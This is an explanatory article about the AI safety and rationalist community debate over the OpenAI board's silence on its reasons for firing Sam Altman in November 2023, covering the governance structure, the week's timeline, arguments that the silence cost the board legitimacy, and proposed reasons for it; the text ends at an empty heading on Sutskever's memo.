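# The AI safety and rationalist debate over the OpenAI board's silence about firing Sam Altman

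## What the board said and did not say in November 2023

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, four members of its six-person board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave the public one sentence of reasons and added almost nothing over the following days. By Monday most of the staff were threatening to quit, and late on Tuesday the four accepted a deal that brought Altman back and removed three of them from the board.

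The four were Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They are the "old board" here, and the "new board" is the one formed after Altman's return. People who worry about dangerous AI have argued ever since about the old board's failure to give reasons beyond its first statement ("the silence").

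### A company under a nonprofit's board

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The research needed billions of dollars, more than the board expected to raise from gifts and grants, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2019), investors could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

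Control stayed with the nonprofit's directors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) notes that OpenAI's Charter instead declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, points out that protecting the charitable purpose depended on how the directors did their job.

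The directors also picked their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a built-in conflict in this arrangement, both at OpenAI and at its rival Anthropic. Each company takes money from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up.

For all this authority, the directors had few ways to use it. They did not run the company. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, argued that hiring and firing the chief executive, and choosing who sat on the board, were the only real powers they had. Any serious disagreement with Altman therefore came down to firing him or putting up with him. (OpenAI replaced the 2019 arrangement in October 2025. A foundation now appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists D'Angelo on the board.)

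Altman had publicly presented the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes that remark alongside one from Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

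Ord's disappointment was common on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people argued about the silence. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a loose community interested in how to reason well. Many rationalists have long thought that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and has steered many of its members into work on AI risk. Mowshowitz, whom readers mostly call Zvi, writes long running accounts of AI news on his own blog and on LessWrong, and EA Forum commenters soon referred each other to his posts for the facts. Many of these readers saw OpenAI as a real-world test of whether directors bound to a mission could hold back a company backed by billions of dollars.

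Some commenters also felt implicated because of the board's ties to effective altruism (EA). McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity at the centre of the movement, and commenters counted Toner as an effective altruist too. The directors OpenAI listed in 2019 already included McCauley and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was close to the movement and had given OpenAI $30 million. The firing also came two weeks after a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, once among EA's largest donors, of fraud. One EA Forum commenter called the firing another case of the same thing. Others answered that Sutskever had probably started it, and that nobody yet knew enough to judge.

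### The announcement

The announcement OpenAI (2023) posted on 17 November gave the board's reason for firing Altman in one sentence. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. It no longer had confidence in him. The rest of the announcement was mostly routine. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive, a search for a permanent one had begun, and the directors were grateful for Altman's "many contributions".

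Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) noted that departing executives usually get faint praise, silence, or a line about spending more time with their family. The public learns nothing from this, and nobody expects a follow-up. The old board instead accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example. Readers could tell that something serious had happened, but not whether it concerned money, the technology or Altman's private life. One EA Forum commenter at first assumed a sex scandal or embezzlement.

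### Friday to Tuesday

According to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chairman, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. On a separate call at 12:23, Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. He resigned within hours. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 reporting, dates the vote to 16 November, the day before these calls. Testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman recalled telling the directors that a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it" and would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom.

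When some of the staff asked Sutskever that day whether this was a coup, he said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. His answer did not reassure them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. McCauley testified at the same 2026 trial that the directors were meanwhile hearing secondhand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

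On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo quoted by Fortune (2023) that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not on the board and was passing on what management had been able to learn from it. His memo ruled out most of the grave explanations without putting anything in their place.

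Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and so did Murati, whom the board had just put in charge. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also sent staff a memo, signed by all four of them, that stood by the decision and repeated their first statement in slightly sharper words, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

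Shear introduced himself in a post at one in the morning on Monday. He wrote that the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly", and promised to hire an independent investigator who would produce a full report (Shear, 2023). In a postscript, he gave the closest thing to an explanation that anyone in authority offered that week: "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that the board's reasoning was completely different, but did not say what it was. Commenters in the rationalist community debated the word "specific". One argued that Shear would have left it out if safety had played no part at all. Another pointed out that he was short of sleep and in a hurry. The second reading seems at least as good, since Shear had spent a single day on the job and was writing a postscript. His sentence does count against the theory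 that the board fired Altman over a quarrel about one product or one safety test. It is still consistent with the board having stopped trusting what Altman told it, about safety among other things.

A few hours later the staff letter appeared. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported that more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed, and The Star's *OpenAI in 'intense discussions' to quell potential staff mutiny* (2023) put the count at more than 700. They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise they might follow the two men to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, which had just hired both and promised a job to everyone else. Much of the letter is about competence, but the signatories also told the directors that, despite many requests for specific facts, "you have never provided any written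 evidence". The signatories were in the middle of a fight, with a job offer in hand and a share sale at an $86 billion valuation in doubt, but the directors did not publicly contradict this claim.

Sutskever was among the first dozen to sign. He had posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he was now calling for his own resignation. That left three other directors. The investor Vinod Khosla told Bloomberg that the outcome depended on D'Angelo. If he gave way as Sutskever had, things would go smoothly, Khosla said, but otherwise there would be "a multi-month legal battle".

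On Tuesday Axios published an account from an unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking. This person said that no single incident had led to the firing. A majority of the directors had come to doubt that they could trust Altman to be candid, and without that trust they could not do their main job, the safe development of increasingly capable technology. They had expected a campaign against them from outside, but not that nearly the whole staff would join it.

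The agreement reached that night created an initial board of three members. They were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into the affair, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. Fortune quoted Shear, who had been in the post for about two days, as calling the deal the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

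During the negotiations, Altman and the directors "jockeyed" in private over what to say publicly and when, according to sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), and at one point Altman offered a public apology. He also wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, which the directors refused, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. So the deal went through without the board supporting or withdrawing its accusation that Altman was "not consistently candid". A week after his return, Semafor's *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman's return* reported that this was still the only reason the board had publicly given, and that some employees were looking for work elsewhere.

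### Who heard what, and when

Complaints about the board's silence often refer to different omissions. A board can fire someone without warning but publish its reasons within the hour. It can explain the decision to staff but not to the press, or only to the new chief executive. An excuse for one omission may not cover another, so it helps to consider them separately.

The board gave little warning before it fired Altman. Murati learned of the decision on Thursday night, Microsoft got about a minute's notice, and the rest of management found out at around the same time as the public. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority to remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or notice. WilmerHale nonetheless remarked on the lack of "advance notice to key stakeholders", in a passage picked out by readers of the EA Forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*.

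After the board's first statement, the public had only leaks and Shear's postscript to explain the firing, and these did not agree. Bloomberg reported that the directors had clashed with Altman over how fast to develop and sell the technology, while Axios's source said the issue was trust. Toner gave no detailed public account until May 2024. In 2026 she testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Altman said in his testimony, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

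Employees heard more than outsiders. They got Sutskever's answers on Friday, Lightcap's memo on Saturday and the directors' own memo on Sunday. But they did not get an example of something false that Altman had told the board. Zvi thought the few examples that did get out were so weak that saying nothing would have been better.

Emmett Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job of interim CEO. Within two days, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had been "left in the dark" and would leave unless the board explained its reasons clearly in writing. Horetski's *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI* relayed the story. Both accounts could be true if Shear had heard the general charge and was now asking for details. Zvi believed that Shear's threat did much to bring about the final compromise.

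The board's silence toward Murati is odder than its silence toward Shear. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that much of the board's information about Altman came from Murati, and that the directors kept quiet partly to avoid exposing her as their source. That might explain what they withheld from everyone else, but, as Zvi objected in *OpenAI #12* in 2025, it does not explain why they could not say so to Murati.

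## The argument that silence cost the board its legitimacy

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and WilmerHale later agreed that they had acted within it. But many people on LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued that the directors lost their legitimacy by refusing to explain themselves, and lost control of the company as a result. Legitimacy here means the willingness of staff, investors and the public to accept a board's decision as one it was entitled to make.

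### Why the board needed to give reasons

The old board's one real power was to fire the chief executive. Using it put other people's jobs and money at risk, and the board could not run OpenAI without those people. So it needed the staff, and to some extent Microsoft, to accept a decision that hurt them. People sometimes do that if they can see what the decision was for, but the directors did not show them. Altman's side talked all weekend, so anyone who wanted to know what had happened got much of the story from the board's opponents.

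Zvi put the core of this in one sentence on 20 November 2023, while almost nothing was known: either the directors had good reasons and needed to share them, or they had no good reasons. Whatever the original justification, he wrote, they had "massively botched" the removal. Two days later, under the heading "Botched Communications", he argued that they had several reasonable explanations to choose from. Altman had been trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for a new chip company. He had also tried to push Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated OpenAI's safety signals below Anthropic's. (Zvi's either-or leaves out a board that has good reasons and cannot share them, which is where most of the later defences begin.)

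A LessWrong commenter compared the board to someone who campaigns for fire sprinklers, shouts "FIRE", sets them off, soaks the building, and then will not tell anyone where the fire was. That person, the commenter argued, should not be surprised when others think about taking away the controls. The commenter was replying to a complaint that OpenAI's Charter was worthless if enforcing it got the directors thrown out, and added that the board had kept its legal right to run OpenAI even if every employee left for Microsoft. On this view, the directors wasted the real power that the Charter had given them.

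The comparison fits the board's announcement because the announcement was an accusation. Another commenter asked why the directors had not said that Altman's style of leadership was wrong for OpenAI at this stage, which would have needed much less support than a charge of dishonesty. On the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), a commenter called Sharmake wrote on 19 November that the effective altruists on the board had probably overreached by giving too little evidence for their charge. But the comparison understates how hard it would have been for the board to explain itself, since saying where a fire is takes a second and Sutskever's case against Altman filled a 52-page memo.

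One LessWrong commenter suggested that, instead of firing Altman, the board could have taken away his board seat and left him as chief executive, appointed more directors, or publicly backed Toner and asked Altman for a plan to catch up with Anthropic on safety. Sceptics replied that a chief executive who wanted control of the board would keep trying to get it, and that a board looks weak when it complains in public about someone it will not fire. Zvi also thought that adding directors with Altman still in place would be unstable. But the milder moves would have put the board's reasons on the record before the crisis, an advantage that nobody in the exchange mentioned. If Altman had ignored a public request in October, everyone could have seen part of the reason for firing him in November.

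The criticism had not softened by March 2024, when WilmerHale finished its work and Altman rejoined the board. An EA Forum commenter asked what had gone wrong with the movement's involvement in OpenAI, and another answered that the lack of communication was an "own goal". This second commenter had spoken to a couple of OpenAI employees and was fairly convinced that they had known as little as everyone else and that their frustration was sincere. The commenter also saw no parallel with the usual quiet executive exit, which both sides agree to in order to save face. The old board had acted alone and against Altman's will, and it got nothing visible in return for staying quiet. A third commenter wrote that the directors' conduct "lost them legitimacy both internally and externally, and eventually lost them everything".

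Secondhand reports of what two employees said are weak evidence about a staff of 770, though they match the complaint in the staff letter. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller view under his own name in 2024, after Toner had described some of the board's reasons on a podcast. He thought firing Altman was the wrong choice because the problems were not severe enough. He also thought this had not been obvious at the time, and that the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred. But he argued that even if they had been right to fire Altman, they then had a duty to explain the decision clearly and convincingly to all the stakeholders, both employees and outsiders.

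If the board owed people an explanation, as Achiam argues, it owed them one even if explaining would not have saved the board. Achiam disagrees with the decision but thinks reasonable directors could have made it, which is close to the view the directors needed their staff to take in November 2023. He is only one employee, and he said this six months later, but his example shows that a board can win some acceptance from people it has not persuaded.

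### The story of an effective altruist coup

The second half of the complaint is about harm to other people. On 20 November Zvi reported talk among investors and founders that the affair would permanently discredit effective altruism and all concern about AI safety. He noted that they said this every week, but this time far more loudly and credibly. A commenter on *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* described Twitter as "full of people laying into EA" for being behind the firing. The commenter, who was sympathetic to the movement, entertained the same explanation and was glad of the firing if the board had acted because Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction.

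In the March 2024 discussion, an EA Forum commenter said that the firing had not been an attempted EA coup, but that a great many people still held this as a "cached explanation", one they repeat without rethinking it. The commenter thought the movement could have avoided this, and thought it a very bad sign that Achiam, who did good work, seemed to dislike effective altruism. LessWrong commenters also shared Ord's worry that the power to fire Altman had not worked as a safeguard.

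Zvi answers that the coup story was false and that Altman's side benefited from it. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi described the fight as "fought largely through control of the public narrative". In November 2025, after Sutskever's deposition in Musk's lawsuit became public, Zvi wrote that the attempt to fire Altman was mostly about ordinary business issues. Zvi called blaming effective altruism and the wider safety movement a "brilliant response" that obscured Altman's misconduct and gave him grounds to remake the board.

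The deposition supports him on who led the effort. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until departures changed the balance of the board. His memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and he named Murati as the source of at least one example. Neither Sutskever nor Murati was on the board as a representative of effective altruism.

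It seems fairer to say that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, including on safety, than to say that the firing was "mostly not about safety". Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board false information about the company's formal safety processes on multiple occasions. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported Murati's sworn statement that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Both complaints are about honesty and safety. Zvi's own post of 20 November 2023 had listed, among the things he thought were known, that the board felt Altman was moving too quickly and with too little concern for safety.

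The word "scapegoat" also suggests a plan, and Zvi's post gives no evidence of one. Some of the hostility was older than the silence. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer well known on LessWrong, pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* report that about two days before the firing, OpenAI executives had discussed on Slack the need to get rid of the company's associations with effective altruism. An explanation from the board would not have removed that hostility, but it might have given people who had no view of the movement another account of the firing to believe.

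This frustrates the board's sympathisers because its first statement now looks accurate. A reader commenting under Zvi's 2025 post wrote that there had been no secret breakthrough or hidden scandal, and that "It was the stated reason."

### Would an explanation have changed the outcome?

In the week of the firing, Zvi asked whether a proper explanation could have won over enough employees, and answered, "We will never know." Two years later he was much more confident. He wrote that if the directors had been forthcoming from the start and had otherwise executed well, the firing would have worked and Murati could have been chief executive. The deposition, which came out in between, shows that the directors had more to say than he knew in 2023, but it does not show how the staff would have reacted. His claim is also about more than the silence, since good execution would have included keeping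 Murati's support, and he considers losing it especially damaging.

Some evidence supports his view. One LessWrong commenter had the impression that public opinion visibly shifted each time a plausible account of the firing came out, including on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Gwern recalled that on the first day everyone, including insiders, expected the firing to stick. According to Gwern's summary of a *New York Times* account, Altman at first meant to cooperate but changed his mind after talking to Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway. If that is right, the outcome was open for at least a few hours.

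The opposing view is that Altman had already won before anyone voted. A LessWrong commenter argued that more than 90 percent of the staff would threaten to leave with him, that a major funder would hire them, that he would keep access to almost all the existing work, and that outside partners preferred his plans. Someone in that position can destroy the organisation, so he controls it if the board's swing voter is unwilling to see it destroyed, regardless of the bylaws. The pending share sale gave Altman more leverage because the staff plainly had a lot to lose. Another commenter repeated a rumour that the sale was worth $3.6 million per employee.

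Most of that list, however, describes the situation on Monday. Microsoft made its offer and the staff signed their letter after a weekend in which the board had explained almost nothing. Their loyalty that day does not show how loyal they would have been on Friday afternoon if the board had given them three documented examples. One commenter pointed out that nobody could tell whether the employees were loyal to the Charter, because nobody had given them concrete evidence that Altman was in conflict with it. The signatures are also a poor guide to private opinion. Toner said in 2024 that staff had faced a choice between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that people were afraid to cross him. Zvi added that everyone knew the signatures would be public and could see Sutskever's name among them. Of the items on the list, only the share sale was in place before the firing, and an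 explanation would not have made the money matter less.

Sutskever's and Murati's actions are harder to reconcile with Zvi's view. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone, since Sutskever had written much of it down and Murati had supplied examples. Yet Sutskever signed the letter, and Murati worked to bring Altman back. When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, Murati said in June 2026 that she had acted once she realised the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise.

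Toner saw the same conduct differently. She testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, "and she didn't realize ..." Toner said Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and did not understand her own pivotal part in doing so.

Murati and Sutskever seem to have changed sides because the company was collapsing, not because the accusations looked false. Knowing the reasons for the firing had not kept them on the board's side, and it is unclear whether telling everyone else on Friday would have stopped the collapse. Murati could probably have helped the board more than another memo from the directors would have. She ran the company's research, product and safety work, the staff knew her, and she could have described Altman's conduct from her own experience.

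### A weak hand, and whether to "play politics"

Soon after the firing, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, suggested on the EA Forum that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman by lending him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, mostly keeping their criticism to themselves, and then firing him without warning. He asked whether they should play politics harder next time, or do less of it and be more principled, or whether they had had little leverage and used it about as well as anyone could expect.

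Gwern agreed that the board was in a weak position. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, helped to fund it, interviewed every person it hired and designed the structure that let the board fire him. Gwern thought people should ask how the directors had ever come to hold power over Altman, rather than how they had let him take over. In Gwern's account, Altman sincerely gave them that power before the company was worth much, and later wanted it back. Gwern thought the directors could have done "Not much, really" about it.

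A reply suggested that years earlier they could have asked Altman for stronger safeguards while he was still well disposed, taken advice from people who understood corporate politics, and publicly made their support conditional on being free to criticise OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter suggested, more modestly, that the directors could have visited the office in the preceding months and introduced themselves to the staff, since people give more weight to an accusation from someone they have met.

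Gwern's view is fairly compatible with the complaint about silence, though the two are often contrasted. A board with a friendly investor and staff who liked it could perhaps have said little without much harm. This board had neither, so its reasons were among the few things it could use in the dispute.

In March 2024 one EA Forum commenter doubted that anything had clearly gone wrong. The commenter argued that the directors had handled a difficult situation as well as they could, and that nobody could call it a failure without knowing how the alternatives would have turned out. That is a fair caution about the outcome, but it does less to excuse the silence, which Achiam could criticise without a view on who would have won. Another commenter thought judgments about what went wrong depended on what people believe about AI. Those who expect today's methods to lead to AGI soon will say the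 mistake was helping OpenAI in the first place, and the board's handling of one weekend matters much less to them.

Records that probably exist could settle some of this disagreement. Staff messages from Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft's offer, would show whether employees were asking for facts or already organising Altman's return. If support for Altman dipped when damaging leaks appeared, that would favour Zvi's argument. If employees with larger shareholdings signed the letter earlier, that would favour the view that Altman already had control. It would also help to know whether the directors asked Murati before the vote to defend the decision in public, and what she answered.

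The disclosures since 2024 are a weaker test, because they reached people after Altman had won. Zvi thinks Altman would now have to behave ten times worse to get into the same trouble. But he also quotes an observer who had seen few people deny that Altman has a problem with lying, and who found that most of his defenders say they do not care because he gets things done. If enough employees already felt that way in November 2023, a full explanation would have changed very little.

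## Reasons offered for staying silent

Zvi called the silence a massive strategic mistake, and in 2024 he was still asking why the directors had made it. He assumed that part of the answer remained hidden. Forum readers, and later the directors, have offered at least six reasons. The old board gave no warning of the firing and withheld information from the public, the staff and its interim chief executives. Most of the reasons excuse only part of this silence.

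### Legal advice

According to Gwern's summary of the *New York Times* account, an outside lawyer told the directors to keep quiet and not respond to Altman's side in the press, which is advice lawyers often give.

In American law, you defame someone by telling other people a false and damaging statement of fact about them. "He lied to us about a safety review" would qualify if it were untrue. Because Altman is a public figure, he would have had to prove that the directors knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. That is hard to prove, but a lawsuit is expensive even if it fails. Directors also normally have a duty to keep the organisation's business confidential and not to harm it needlessly, and OpenAI's share sale was still pending. If a dismissal may end up in court, any explanation the directors give can be used as evidence. A director who gives three reasons on Friday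 and a fourth on Monday could be accused of inventing the fourth.

Both sides had lawsuits in mind that weekend. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes texts in which Altman wondered what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". In her first interview, that December, Toner complained that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023). One of its lawyers had told her that she would breach her duties by not resigning. She still declined to give details of the firing.

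Legal caution is a fair reason for withholding details from the public. It is a weaker reason for not telling the staff, since California law gives employers some protection when they explain a dismissal in good faith to people with a real interest in it, although a memo to 770 people would probably have leaked within hours. Legal caution hardly applies to Murati or Shear, whom the directors could have briefed with a lawyer present.

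One objection to the defamation explanation is that the directors had already accused Altman of dishonesty, and they repeated the charge in their Sunday memo. If they were mainly worried about defamation, they could have announced only a loss of confidence. A lawyer might answer that "not consistently candid" is vague enough to pass for opinion, while a court can test a dated example. But truth is a defence to defamation, so an example backed by emails is also easier to defend.

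Zvi suggested a related reason at the time, that details would make a reconciliation harder. Altman's texts give this some support, since he asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Directors discussing his return could hardly publish a list of his lies. This might explain their silence on Saturday and Sunday, but not on Friday.

The account of the lawyer's advice comes from press reporting. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?* paraphrases a post by a reporter covering the 2026 trial. It relays the impression that the board had poor legal guidance and adds that the evidence did not show whether the board had sought any. Toner said in 2024 that the board's legal team knew of the plan, which means the directors did have lawyers. Legal advice is normally confidential, so the lack of testimony about it is weak evidence either way.

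### No single decisive example

In November 2023, Zvi guessed that the directors had no single decisive piece of evidence and knew that anything less would look feeble. He argued that any one incident seems ordinary because all chief executives manipulate people and withhold information to some extent. A longer list helps less than it should, in his view, because people who hear ten examples often judge the case by the weakest one instead of adding them up.

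Considering the incidents together is the better method, and it can make a strong case from weak pieces of evidence. If each of ten incidents is twice as likely when a chief executive is deceitful as when he is just busy and forgetful, one incident proves little, but all ten together favour deceit by about a thousand to one (2¹⁰). This only works if the incidents are independent. Ten stories from one unhappy colleague are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Still, a director who had seen incidents accumulate for years could reasonably be convinced and have no quick way to convince an engineer on the Friday afternoon of the firing.

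This reason could excuse some vagueness towards the public and perhaps the staff, but not silence towards Shear, who had good reason to listen to a long list. The board could also have published its three best examples and said there were more. Zvi thought one would be enough. He called Altman's attempt to remove Toner over her paper a smoking gun, though he understood why the directors did not expect other people to see it that way.

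### Protecting the people who complained

Some of the evidence came from executives who would work under Altman again if the firing failed. A specific example can reveal who provided it, particularly if it comes from a conversation between only two people.

Fear of retaliation was plausible at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the company's exit agreement. Altman confirmed that the company's documents had contained a provision for taking back vested equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he was embarrassed by it. Those terms applied to people leaving the company, so they are only indirect evidence of what an executive risked by complaining and staying.

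Confidentiality is a good reason for keeping an executive's screenshots from the public and the staff. But the directors had also seen a good deal for themselves. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published parts of Toner's deposition that describe several such incidents:

- D'Angelo was at a dinner where other guests asked him how OpenAI's startup fund worked. He emailed the board about it, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
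- In April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should step down. By Toner's account, the conflict clearly did not meet the test the directors had agreed on.
- Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea.

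The board could have described any of these without exposing an employee.

### Keeping it from Altman

If one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman had changed sides, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. He had tried to get Toner removed weeks before. So the directors had good reason to think he would use any warning to break up their majority.

A LessWrong commenter thought the board had gone too far, almost behaving as if Altman were a hostile superintelligent AI with superhuman powers of persuasion that had to be shut down before it could speak. The commenter argued that it would have been more honourable to call all six directors together and let Altman respond. The commenter also questioned whether the four directors who fired him were sure enough of their decision if they thought he might talk one of them out of it on the spot.

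OpenAI's side made much the same criticism at the trial. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their account, had not pulled either man's personnel file, and had no input from Microsoft or any other investor.

The directors' need for surprise ended once Altman had joined the video call at noon on Friday, so it can excuse only the lack of warning before then.

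### Four directors with different motives

The four directors may have had different reasons for firing Altman. Any joint statement had to be one that all four would sign, which favoured something short and vague. One LessWrong commenter described the majority as separate factions that had briefly come together, and Sutskever's later testimony fits this fairly well. He said he had found Toner's paper a strange thing for a director to write, close to obviously inappropriate, and had at one point supported removing her. He was also very unhappy about a proposal to merge with Anthropic after the firing, and recalled that the other directors were more open to it. Toner disputes his version, though she testified that a merger was worth considering among difficult options.

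This may explain how the board came to publish one sentence, but it is a poor excuse for adding nothing to it. The directors also had more in common than this theory implies. In McCauley's deposition, which Heath quotes, a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had played a part in the firing:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, which was not so.
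- He had not disclosed a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed that McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model.

The wording is the lawyer's, and McCauley testified roughly two years after the event. Even so, the list would fit on half a page, and little in it depends on the directors sharing a philosophy of AI.

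### A secret about dangerous technology

In the first days after the firing, one EA Forum commenter thought the directors might well have evidence of something serious that, by its nature, they could not disclose. If OpenAI had found a dangerous new technique, describing it could help others copy it, and directors with a duty to humanity ought to accept looking foolish to keep it secret. This would excuse silence towards the public and most of the staff, but not towards a new chief executive, who would be in charge of the technique.

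The old board probably did not stay silent to protect a secret about an AI capability. It could have said that it had a safety reason it could not describe, and shown the evidence to an outsider whom people trust, but it did neither. Toner said in her December 2023 interview that the issue was trust, not AI safety, and none of the six incidents McCauley confirmed involves a secret capability.

### Toner's account in 2024

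Toner described the firing at length in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and "in some cases" lied outright to the board. She still could not share every example but gave four: the unannounced launch of ChatGPT, Altman's undisclosed ownership of the startup fund, his inaccurate accounts of the company's few formal safety processes, and lies he told other directors to push her off the board after her paper came out. Zvi asked for clarification and confirmed that the first two involved withholding information, not lying.

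Some of the response fit Zvi's point about weak examples. A commenter on the EA Forum noted that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and that developers had been able to use the underlying model for months, so perhaps the launch was not worth reporting to the board. Zvi agreed that the omission was not so bad on its own. The investor Paul Graham disputed Toner's side remark that the startup incubator Y Combinator had once fired Altman, saying it had only made him choose between two jobs. Bret Taylor, speaking for the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", but did not dispute any of her examples.

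Toner said that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, but that the directors had stopped believing him as the cases accumulated. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she held to this under oath, testifying that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the firing. She also testified that hearing about ChatGPT from Twitter had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board and added that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", California Insider reported.

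Her timeline makes the board look worse. In October 2023, she said, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman, described a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and provided screenshots as evidence. The directors considered firing him for more than a month before they did it. They believed that Altman would fight them if he suspected anything, so they told almost no one except their lawyers.

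Zvi objected that the directors had to expect Altman to fight back, and could have used the weeks without a leak to prepare a clear statement and ask the executives to go on the record. His point about the statement is very hard to answer, because the four directors and their lawyers could have drafted a page of reasons without telling anyone new. Asking the executives to go on the record would have carried some risk.

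One small piece of evidence suggests that the board members who fired Altman talked for a month and then acted in a hurry. An EA Forum commenter was arranging a call that week with Helen Toner, one of those members, and she had offered Thursday, which turned out to be the day of the vote. The commenter guessed that the firing had become urgent only a day or two beforehand.

### Sutskever's memo and deposition

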